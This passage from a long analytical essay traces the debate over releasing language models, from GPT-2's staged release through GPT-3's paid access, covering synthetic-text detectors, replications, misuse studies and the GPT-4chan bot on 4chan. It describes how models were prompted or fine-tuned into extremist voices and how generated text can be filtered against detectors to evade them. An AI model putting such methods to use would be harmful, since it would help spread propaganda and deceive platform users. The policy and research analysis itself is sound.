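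The models' output sometimes mixed in arguments from the opposing side. In one passage, the right-wing version called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to its attack on Islam. The researchers traced this partly to the manifesto of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, which sets out arguments against Christianity in order to refute them. The model had learned the language of both sides but did not reliably separate them.

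The study showed that specialists could make GPT-2 produce recognisable propaganda in four styles. The Middlebury team had not yet tested whether readers would take it for the work of real extremists, and was planning a survey of experts and laypeople to find out. The team also had not looked for extremist groups using GPT-2 this way, or measured whether the text would recruit anyone. OpenAI wrote in its November summary that extremist groups "can use GPT-2 for misuse", which is fair as a statement about what is possible, but the study had shown only researchers doing it.

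OpenAI did not offer hosted fine-tuning in 2019, so publishing the weights of the largest GPT-2 model let extremists do something they could not do by prompting it through a website, though they could already do most of it with the smaller models.

### Detecting synthetic text

If platforms could reliably recognise GPT-2's output, publishing the model would do less harm. OpenAI first tested a simple classifier that used only the words and pairs of words in a passage. Half the test passages came from web pages and half from GPT-2, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was 88% accurate when the GPT-2 passages came from the smallest model, but 74% accurate when they came from the full model. Larger models are harder to detect because they imitate the statistics of human writing more closely.

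Detection also depends on how a user generates the text. Those figures are for text generated by letting GPT-2 choose among all possible next words. Users can instead restrict it to the 40 most likely words, which makes the text more predictable. With that setting, the same classifier scored 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. Solaiman and colleagues describe a study by Daphne Ippolito and co-workers in which human judges, unlike the classifier, found the restricted text harder to recognise, presumably because it contains fewer odd words.

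OpenAI's better detector used RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. OpenAI fine-tuned it on human and GPT-2 writing, and it recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy. But a detector trained only on text made with the 40-word restriction did no better than guessing on text made without it. A detector trained on output from a third setting, which draws from a pool of likely words that varies in size, worked well on all three settings.

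Detection was also less accurate on short passages. OpenAI ran its main test on passages of several hundred words, and accuracy rose above 90% only when passages reached about 70 words. OpenAI had feared that people would fake product reviews, comments and social media posts, many of which are shorter than that.

Even on long passages, a detector with 95% accuracy can be wrong about most of the texts it flags, because most text online is not synthetic. Suppose that 100 texts out of 10,000 come from a language model and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It correctly flags 95 synthetic texts and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged texts are synthetic, so a platform that deleted them all would remove about five human texts for every synthetic one.

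| Accuracy on both kinds of text | Synthetic texts caught, of 100 | Human texts wrongly flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flagged texts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 1 | 99% |

The lower rows show why OpenAI said in August that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November it said that its new detector was not accurate enough to use alone.

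A platform can do better by judging accounts instead of single posts. At 95% accuracy, a person who writes 20 posts will have about one of them flagged, while an account run by a language model will have about 19. The errors are not independent, since someone with an unusual style may trigger the detector repeatedly, but the difference is large enough to be useful. The Middlebury researchers made a related point about Grover, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that both writes and detects fake news. In a small test, Grover missed most of the text from their fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing, so a few flags on one account are enough to arouse suspicion.

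Platforms also use evidence unrelated to wording, such as how fast an account posts, how many accounts share an IP address and who is connected to whom. Solaiman and colleagues expected such evidence to remain important even if synthetic text became impossible to recognise. This partly reassured them, because a propagandist with unlimited free text still has to get past these checks. This was probably OpenAI's best argument for release on grounds of defence, and it applied to later models as much as to GPT-2.

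OpenAI also said that publishing the full model would help people build detectors. This was a weaker reason, because OpenAI had already published samples from all four model sizes in May, and RoBERTa was better at detecting GPT-2's output than a GPT-2 model of the same size. The weights would mainly help researchers who wanted to study fine-tuned versions, which were harder to detect. When OpenAI used GPT-2's own probabilities as a detector, fine-tuning the generator on Amazon reviews cut accuracy from about 84% to 76%. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the RoBERTa detector could also help attackers, who could check their text against it before posting.

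### Whether the absence of misuse settled anything

OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It cited other findings in support of the release, including that people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest model's, and that developers had built useful tools with the smaller models, such as ones for completing code and correcting grammar. OpenAI also knew that other groups had rebuilt GPT-2, so withholding the weights could no longer stop a determined attacker from getting a similar model.

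The lack of misuse was some evidence about spam and amateur trolling, though not much. Anyone could download the small GPT-2 from February and the medium one from May. The 774-million-parameter model, which readers found almost as believable as the full version, was public for about three months before the full release. If these models had made spam much easier to produce, somebody would probably have shared or sold a tool for it, and OpenAI was watching some of the places where that might happen. This counts against the fear of an immediate flood of spam. It is weaker evidence about what would happen once the models became more reliable, which OpenAI expected to make misuse more likely.

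OpenAI hardly tested the fear that governments would use GPT-2 for propaganda. A competent covert operation would have left no trace on the forums OpenAI watched, and no detector could have reliably picked its text out of ordinary traffic. OpenAI would have found the same thing whether governments had ignored GPT-2 or used it successfully.

It is also unclear what evidence would have stopped the release. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plan, but it did not say how bad either would have to be. Middlebury then showed that GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda on request, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. That was defensible, because the smaller models could do much the same and nobody had found extremists using them. But because OpenAI had not set a threshold in advance, outsiders could not tell whether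 the evidence had persuaded it to release the model or had just not been bad enough to stop it.

Jack Clark later wrote, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that people who make this kind of forecast can foresee the right harms without knowing their timing, scale or severity. Clark considers this a serious problem when they use those harms to justify policy in the present. On that view, if OpenAI expected misuse in 2019, the quiet nine months showed that it was wrong about the timing, but did not settle whether the rest of its forecast was right.

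### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

Six years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers could prepare only by practising on weaker systems, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave its decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example. By then it expected gradual progress, and said the way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from how people used it.

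Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes an earlier, harsher wording in which the caution was "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. That comes closer to admitting a mistake than "outsized", which could describe a deliberate margin of safety.

Miles Brundage, who had signed the May 2019 update and helped write the report on staged release, accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Brundage called the GPT-2 release fully consistent with OpenAI's current approach, because the company had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said that none of this depended on expecting a sudden leap. He accepted that publishing everything at once would probably have turned out fine, but denied that this made it a responsible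 choice given what people knew at the time.

Brundage has the stronger argument on the main point. A decision made under uncertainty can be reasonable even if the danger never appears, and in February 2019 nobody had surveyed readers, tested detectors or looked for spammers. In its 2019 posts, OpenAI justified the delay by the risk of misuse and did not mention a sudden leap to general intelligence. But the 2025 account has some basis. Cameron, Shevlane's source at OpenAI, said withholding the model was partly a symbolic step towards new norms, which amounts to practising on a weak system, whatever OpenAI believed about how AI would progress. In 2024 Clark, another of the people responsible, described the episode as one in which "wild-eyed technologists" had made some very confident claims.

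Brundage's larger concern was that a company that treats GPT-2 as a lesson in needless alarm may come to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it delays anything. The 2019 results show how hard that evidence would be to get, since OpenAI spent nine months looking and could still say almost nothing about the attackers it considered most dangerous.

Mowshowitz defended the delay on similar grounds, calling GPT-2 a real jump in ability whose effects nobody understood. He wrote that the concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight", and that the point of releasing in steps is to learn a model's effects while the developer can still turn it off. This argument fits a hosted service better than GPT-2, because OpenAI could not recall weights it had already released. If spammers had started using the 774-million-parameter model in September, OpenAI could only have withheld the full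 version.

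## 2019 to 2022: others rebuild and publish comparable models

OpenAI knew in February 2019 that others could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped that few would do so soon. Students announced two reproductions within about six months. Over the next three years, volunteers, Meta and an international research project published much larger models. After each release, critics of withholding could argue that someone else would publish a comparable model anyway. That argument is stronger against some of OpenAI's concerns than others, because people who can train a large model rarely send spam.

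### Two student copies of GPT-2

In early June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of GPT-2 with the full 1.5 billion parameters. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* puts the work at about 200 hours and €600 to €800. Leahy paid nothing for the expensive part, a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, because Google lent the chips to researchers and asked for few credentials. Leahy had never used these chips or trained this type of model, and planned to publish the copy on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to.

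Leahy made the full case for release on 6 June and dropped the plan on 13 June. An hour's conversation with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI had not changed the decision, but a talk with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, did. Leahy still stood by most of the original case but now thought that GPT-2 mattered less than the precedent it might set. Leahy reasoned that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers should be used to respecting one another's safety concerns by then.

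The copy also performed much worse than GPT-2. Leahy's *Addendum* reports a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, compared with GPT-2's 8.6, which was worse even than the record GPT-2 had beaten. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could, so small differences in the training set-up must have caused the poor results. He still kept the model private, partly because someone might save computing time by starting from it, and partly because publishing it would have undercut his message.

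Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, broke the precedent after about two months by publishing the weights of a working copy of GPT-2 in August 2019. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reports perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. The students had no experience with language models. They adapted code from another project and rebuilt the training data from Reddit links, as OpenAI had described. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, matching Howard's February estimate, but Google donated it.

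Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to show that OpenAI's delay rested on a false belief that GPT-2 was hard to copy, and to give defenders a model to work with. They showed that anyone with $50,000 or a sponsor could copy it, which didn't prove that the average spammer could. Once they posted the weights, however, spammers could use a comparable model without paying to train one.

*How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August 2019 OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full GPT-2 model, some of which had also chosen a staged release. When several groups hold the same model, the least cautious one effectively decides whether it is released, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. In November, Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2.

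### Grover and the case for publishing a generator

Gokaslan and Cohen adapted their code from Grover, a system that both writes and detects fake news. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, trained it in three sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Grover gave users more control than GPT-2 did. They could specify a headline, a date and a newspaper to imitate, and get an article to match. Paid raters gave articles from known propaganda sites an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and gave Grover's rewrites 2.42.

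Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing generators was critical, because the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself. After training on 5,000 machine-written articles and 5,000 human-written ones, the largest Grover model classified new articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. Their explanation is that a generator usually avoids the words it rates least likely, while a human writer sometimes uses them. A detector that assigns similar probabilities to words can detect that the unlikely ones are missing.

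The 92% came from the largest Grover, which had about four times as many parameters as its biggest rivals. Among detectors with roughly 350 million parameters, Grover scored 79.5% and the best rival 70%, about half the advantage. A detector that had seen very few articles from the attacker's model did no better than guessing until the researchers added examples from a smaller Grover, which raised its score to about 78%. Solaiman and colleagues then found the opposite ranking for GPT-2, with RoBERTa detecting its text better than a GPT-2 detector of equal capacity. If that holds generally, defenders need many samples of a generator's output more than they need its weights.

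Detectors can also help attackers, as OpenAI admitted about its own. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when Grover's developers used the detector to discard the articles it caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many such articles.

Grover's developers were more cautious in practice than their slogan suggested. They published the smaller models but at first required research teams to apply for the largest. They gave it to more than 30 teams, then opened it to everyone some months later. Rowan Zellers defended this in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. Zellers argued that Grover could not yet do much damage, because a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep it on message, and a serious adversary could spend $35,000 on training a copy or pay for something bigger. The point about labour applies to every attacker,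 but the point about training a copy applies only to rich ones, not to small fraudsters who will use whatever is free. Zellers was also unhappy that one team had invented the rules and checked every applicant itself, and suggested that reviewers might vote on whether to release a model.

Richard Socher of Salesforce also changed his position. He had dismissed the danger of GPT-2 in February 2019, but when Salesforce published a text generator later that year, he accepted that such models were dangerous. He argued that this was a reason for openness, because researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse.

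### Who gains from a published model

Shevlane and Dafoe separate two questions that replication arguments usually treat as one: whether an attacker would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from other attackers, and whether the attacker could use it after publication. The people who gain most from a model's release are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the work but not to produce it. People who could have built the model themselves gain little, and people who cannot run it gain nothing.

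Who falls in the zone depends on what the researcher publishes. A new idea mostly helps experts who were close to having it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and weights help people who can't afford training. For GPT-2 in 2019, a government propaganda agency was above the zone because it could easily afford the $50,000. A teenager who had never run a program was below it. A spammer who could write a simple script but would not risk $50,000 on an experiment was inside it.

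Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, all of them publish, and each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe propose that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good reply to a laboratory considering the first release, but it was less useful to OpenAI in November 2019, when a comparable model was already online and could not be withdrawn.

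They apply the same tests to defenders. In 2019, companies such as Facebook did much of the work of catching fake accounts and articles. These companies employed many AI researchers and could build a text generator whenever they wanted, so publication helped them less than it helped spammers. Publication did help university researchers without much money, but Grover's application scheme had already shown a way to give them access without giving it to everyone.

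Even a well-equipped defender may have nothing to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used speech software to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's reliance on voice to recognise each other. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant share of cases. The strength of that conclusion depends on how many would-be attackers sit in the middle zone, a number the paper does not give.

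### EleutherAI's models and its reasons

Leahy soon came to support open release. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, at first a chat group for people who wanted to rebuild GPT-3 in the open. OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-3 but offered the model only through hosted access. Stella Biderman, a member of EleutherAI's core team, later told the US Senate that the founders thought this restriction stifled research on such models' abilities and biases.

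| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Who could have the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Anyone, with few conditions |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone, with few conditions |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone, with few conditions |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Researchers on request, for non-commercial use |
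| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone, under a licence that bans certain uses |

InfoQ (2021) reported that Leahy had responded on the group's blog to early concerns about misuse of these models. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* first argues that safety researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. It also argues that models the size of GPT-3 were safe enough to share because GPT-3 had been in use without catastrophe. EleutherAI added that it would not publish a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. It therefore accepted that some weights should stay private, but it drew the line at dangers on the scale of world-ending AI, so a model could easily meet its standard for release and still be very effective for producing spam.

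EleutherAI also argued that more than 99% of the harm from GPT-3 came from publishing the paper, which showed that a simple method worked given enough money. Companies in several countries were already building their own versions. EleutherAI guessed, without giving data, that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do more than 99% of the damage, and that nobody could keep the technology from them. This is plausible for state propaganda, but a great many small offenders produce spam and harassment.

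The post added that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, "just about anyone can". The volunteers never built one, and their largest model had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from late 2022, found that Meta was the first to replicate GPT-3 successfully, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. All the publicly known models of that class seem to have come from AI companies with more than $10 million, sometimes working with universities or governments. The main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by finding skilled engineers.

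The post's last reason was that keeping models private treats a symptom, because troll farms were cheap and social media already amplified falsehoods. A company that put its model behind a paid service could therefore claim to have made people safer at almost no cost to itself. EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, as Zhang had two years earlier. Leahy told VentureBeat that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper whether or not his group released anything.

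*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) restates the case for release more sharply. It observes that people who want to withhold language models propose to stop others from using them, but not to stop using them themselves. It also considers companies and governments far more likely than "a random individual" to do large-scale harm. That is surely true of any one individual, but it leaves out the combined harm that many spammers could do, and Shevlane and Dafoe had already warned against judging a release by its most capable attackers alone. The paper's argument about benefits is stronger, because it lists studies that earlier public models had made possible, including work on how much of their training text models memorise. It also reports that the model can run on two high-end gaming cards or one professional graphics card, which a student or a fraudster could borrow.

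### OPT-175B and BLOOM

Meta released OPT-175B on 3 May 2022. The model card in *OPT* (2022) lists models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, all under a non-commercial licence. Meta posted the smaller models for download but granted access to the largest only by application, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. It said the non-commercial terms were meant to prevent misuse. It also said that restricted access to other companies' models had kept researchers from studying problems such as bias and toxic language.

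Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost Meta $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, mostly because of better chips. It also estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get the weights. This was the first model of its class that far more people could get than could build.

BigScience, a project of more than a thousand researchers organised by the AI company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and let anyone download it from July 2022 without an application. To limit misuse, the licence prohibits users from producing false information in order to harm others, impersonating or harassing people, or presenting the model's text without saying that a machine wrote it. Users must also impose these restrictions on anyone to whom they give the model or a modified version.

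The uses the licence bans overlap heavily with those OpenAI listed in 2019 as reasons for withholding GPT-2, so BigScience feared similar misuse but chose a licence instead of withholding the weights. The licence gives the project grounds to act against a company that publicly breaks the terms, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous spammer.

### GPT-4chan

The best-known misuse of an open model in this period was GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, created it by fine-tuning GPT-J on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan and a gathering place for extremists. Other researchers had already collected and published the posts as a dataset. GPT-4chan wrote fluent racist, sexist and conspiratorial messages in the board's style.

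Kilcher then connected the model to the board, where it started threads and replied to people without supervision. Its posts were not labelled as automated. By Kilcher's count it produced about 15,000 posts in one day, more than a tenth of the board's total. Some users praised what it wrote or argued with it. Others grew suspicious and tried to expose it, but most users seem not to have known they were talking to a program. On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released the model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, where people could download it or try it in a browser.

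Researchers objected mostly to the experiment on the forum. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher in Adelaide, said that no research ethics board would have approved it, because Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge or consent. More than 300 researchers and other specialists signed a statement condemning the deployment, though they acknowledged that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. Kilcher's defenders could reply that /pol/ was already full of messages like the bot's, and nobody showed that the bot had changed anyone's views or driven anyone to violence.

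In the discussion on the model's page, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting on 4chan inappropriate. The company first restricted access to GPT-4chan and then disabled downloads, but people who already had copies could keep using them. GPT-J, the model it was built on, remained available, so anyone with the forum dataset and some skill could repeat the work. In 2023 the seller of a chatbot for criminals said that the chatbot also ran on GPT-J.

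This was automated abuse, one of the harms OpenAI had listed in 2019, and it took place on a real public forum. The Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing three years earlier but had kept their models off the forums. Kilcher needed no company's permission, because EleutherAI had published the weights. Few trolls could have fine-tuned a model with six billion parameters, as Kilcher did, but the Hugging Face page let them use his without training a model themselves.

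### When delay still helps

Delaying a model's release can still do some good after others have learned to copy it, provided that those able to copy it are few and also hold back. This was nearly the case in mid-2019. Leahy had a weak copy of GPT-2 and kept it private, and several other groups had said little or were releasing in stages. Spammers gained nothing from these efforts until Gokaslan and Cohen posted their weights. It is therefore more useful for a developer to forecast when somebody will publish an equivalent model than when somebody can build one, because publication may come much later.

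Models that cost more to train take longer to replicate. A working public copy of GPT-2 took six months, while one of GPT-3 took almost two years and a company the size of Meta. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper by about four months and that DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher, a better model, by about nine. It says both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up imitators. A laboratory that announces a powerful model with a warning but withholds the weights may therefore lead others to replicate it sooner.

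A spammer who had the weights also needed the skill to run them. By the same estimates, running BLOOM for a day in 2022 cost about $240 and produced 150 million words, but setting it up would have taken a very good computer science graduate up to three months. Generating the same amount of text with OpenAI's hosted GPT-3 cost about $4,000 and required almost no skill, so an unskilled spammer was better off using GPT-3, provided OpenAI did not notice the misuse. A year-long campaign producing as much text as 1% of Twitter would have needed around ten specialists and about $400,000 for computing and wages, resources that a government or a large criminal business would have.

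*Beyond Release* (2025) gives monitoring and control as the usual motives for keeping weights private. Once others have replicated a model, these motives hold only while the public copies are worse or harder to use than the hosted version. That gap narrows as computing gets cheaper and other people write simpler software. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports that by May 2024 anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on a rented server in an hour and a half. A spammer could then afford to replicate the model but had no reason to, because much better models were available for free.

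## 2020 to March 2023: companies keep their models behind paid or internal access

OpenAI released GPT-2's full weights after nine months, but it did not release GPT-3's. It published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened a private test of access through an API two weeks later. Until early 2023, most companies with models this strong either sold access in the same way or kept the models for their own staff.

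### Why OpenAI sold access to GPT-3

The API was OpenAI's first commercial product, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*. Users could often set the model a task by putting a few examples at the start of a request. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by noting that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses.

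OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and hard to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights, while small businesses could use the API. Third, an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse. OpenAI found the uses of its models hard to predict, so it thought it was safer to start with a few customers and add more over time than to publish weights it could not take back.

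To prevent the misuse it had feared with GPT-2, OpenAI approved customers individually and reviewed each product before launch. Reviewers asked who would use the product, how risky it was and how freely people could generate text with it. They favoured products in which a person checked the output or the developer capped its length. OpenAI said it would cut off customers for harassment, spam, radicalisation, astroturfing or intentional deception. These cover most of the misuse it had listed in 2019.

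The second reason weakens the third. If only large companies could run GPT-3, an ordinary spammer could have done little with the weights, at least until computing got cheaper or someone with a big cluster offered the model to others without rules. Governments could have used the weights at once, but OpenAI had never expected to hold governments back for long. The API let people with no technical skill use GPT-3, which is partly why OpenAI needed to monitor its use.

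### Microsoft's licence

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would mean changing its focus. In a passage quoted by TechTalks, it said it would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. A year later it was offering a product, its API, as well as licensing its technology. On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) announced the same deal without the word "exclusive" and told API customers that nothing would change for them. According to GeekWire, other companies could still use the API, but only Microsoft would get the code and the advances behind it.

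Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI" because it had effectively become a for-profit company. But Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought OpenAI was still trying to benefit humanity and had to earn money to compete with corporate laboratories.

The licence was consistent with OpenAI's fear of misuse, since Microsoft was unlikely to send spam and could keep the model secure. But the deal also showed that OpenAI would share the technology itself with a commercial partner, while academics who wanted to study the model could only apply for API access. Tens of thousands of people applied to the academic programme, and OpenAI started by admitting a very limited number.

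OpenAI's commercial interest in GPT-3 made its safety reason harder to judge. With GPT-2, outsiders could see that OpenAI published the weights after finding little misuse. If it had found equally little misuse of GPT-3 and published those weights, OpenAI would have lost its revenue from the model and Microsoft its exclusive rights. OpenAI kept the weights, screened its first customers strictly and relaxed the screening as it gained experience, but a company would have done the same whether it cared only about misuse or only about sales. OpenAI also set no threshold at which it would release the weights.

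A profit motive does not make a model less dangerous. Whether GPT-3 was worth restricting depended on what people could do with it, and two groups of outside researchers tested that.

### What GPT-3 could do for extremists

Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing in 2019, and OpenAI later gave them early access to the GPT-3 API. They reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) that GPT-3 needed only a short prompt to write like a white supremacist mass shooter. GPT-2 had needed a large collection of manifestos and 10 to 12 hours of training on a modest rented machine, and even then everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto.

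In one test, researchers asked GPT-3 about QAnon, a conspiracy theory built on anonymous posts by a supposed government insider. It answered neutrally that there was no evidence that the posts' author was a military intelligence official. The researchers then put three questions and answers written from a believer's point of view before the same questions, which took seconds and required no retraining. This time the model answered that the author was a high-level insider exposing the "Deep State".

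GPT-3 could also imitate a conversation. Given a thread from Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum, it added posts from several invented users with different opinions. It wrote anti-Semitic comments in Russian from English instructions, though with more grammatical mistakes than in English. Every example McGuffie and Newhouse published came from the first or second attempt, so they were not choosing the best of many outputs.

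The study is good evidence that extremist text had become much easier to produce, but weak evidence about recruitment, because McGuffie and Newhouse judged the text themselves by comparing it with earlier research on how people become radicalised online. They recommended a survey to find out whether readers would believe the text.

McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's precautions strong. They were more worried that somebody would build a copy of GPT-3 without filters or monitoring, which volunteers at EleutherAI had started trying to do two months earlier.

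### What GPT-3 could do for propagandists

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a broader study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, in 2021. OpenAI gave CSET's researchers free access to GPT-3, and they tried it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

| Task | How GPT-3 did |
|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Very well, with little human help |
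| Turn a headline into a news story with a given slant | Well, and consistently so after fine-tuning |
| Rewrite a news article from another point of view | Reasonably well, in a small test |
| Invent new conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon | Copied the style easily, with unknown effect on believers |
| Target a religious or racial group with divisive messages | Credible messages within minutes, with a person's help |
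| Change readers' views on a foreign policy question | Some readers changed their position, after people had picked the messages |

GPT-3 did best when a person wrote the prompts and checked the results. When researchers asked it for an article about a June 2020 protest near the White House, it called Donald Trump "Mayor Trump". After they corrected such mistakes, most of their colleagues had trouble telling whether a person or a machine had written the article, according to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021).

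For the last task, CSET surveyed people about withdrawing from Afghanistan and about sanctions on China. On sanctions, some respondents first read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. According to CSET's summary, the share opposed to sanctions doubled, while Breaking Defense reports the researchers as saying that these respondents were 50% more likely to oppose sanctions than a control group. Either effect would be large for five short messages. But respondents answered soon after reading, and Micah Musser, one of the researchers, stressed that nobody knew how long the change would last.

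The CSET survey also can't show whether GPT-3 was more persuasive than the people propagandists already employ. A later experiment on 8,221 Americans compared six articles from real covert propaganda campaigns with articles GPT-3 wrote on the same subjects. Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), a summary of the experiment, reports that readers found GPT-3's articles almost as persuasive as the originals. Kreps and colleagues had found that GPT-2's articles did little to change people's views on policy, so the 2019 fear looks more reasonable for GPT-3 than for GPT-2. The benefit to a propagandist would still be lower cost, since GPT-3's text was no more convincing than what people were already writing.

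CSET concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the people in a disinformation operation but would let them produce decent messages on a much larger scale. It thought China and Russia could almost certainly train and run such a system themselves if they wanted to, so withholding GPT-3 would not protect anyone from those two governments. CSET recommended targeting the fake accounts that spread messages instead of trying to work out who wrote the text. Musser said it would not be surprising if someone was already using language models this way, but that there was no good way to find out.

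### OpenAI reviews two years of misuse

OpenAI monitored its API, so it could see more than outsiders could. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which Miles Brundage and seven co-authors published on 3 March 2022, describes what the company had learned.

OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations. It had designed its rules and detection to catch misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. It stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these purposes, and others were more common than it had expected. It gave the examples of spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

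OpenAI had included spam in its 2019 list of possible GPT-2 misuses and banned it from the API in 2020, but it misjudged how much spam there would be compared with political manipulation. Racist role-play was further from OpenAI's predictions. The 2019 list included abusive social media posts, which have a victim who reads them, while a person acting out a racist story with a chatbot may be the only reader. Such role-play breaks OpenAI's rules but does much less harm than a false rumour before an election.

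OpenAI also limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then let a small number of customers generate longer text as a trial and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. By 2022 it thought short posts that spread or drew attention to misleading content might be the greater danger. CSET's finding that GPT-3 was best at writing short messages is consistent with this view.

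OpenAI also admitted that it had originally treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text out of its training data less thoroughly than it might have. It had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. The limits it had set on how fast customers could send requests, which were meant to prevent spam, turned out to help honest customers control their spending. OpenAI had recently ended the waiting list for the API, saying it was now more confident that it could detect misuse and respond.

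These findings are the best evidence from the period about what people tried to do with a language model, but OpenAI published few numbers. "Hundreds" could be a large or a tiny share of its users. OpenAI did not say how many were spammers, how much spam they had produced before it stopped them, or whether any of it sold anything. It said only that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents later that year.

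The small number of influence operations OpenAI caught is also hard to interpret. OpenAI screened applicants and said publicly that it was looking for propaganda, so a competent government agency had good reason to stay away or hide what it was doing. A spammer with less to lose might take the risk. OpenAI caught only people who got past its screening and were then careless enough to be noticed, so they are a poor sample of everyone who might want to misuse a language model.

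OpenAI noted that its lessons applied mainly to other companies offering APIs, though it expected some to be useful to people considering open release. The review suggests that there was demand for spam and racist text. The people OpenAI cut off could have turned to a model that nobody monitored, but the review cannot show how many did. In early 2022 public models were weaker and took real skill to run, so someone removed from the API might have given up.

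The review also supports hosted access because OpenAI was wrong about which misuse would be common and found out only by seeing what its customers were doing. EleutherAI could not have made the same correction for its own models.

### How much monitoring costs a propagandist

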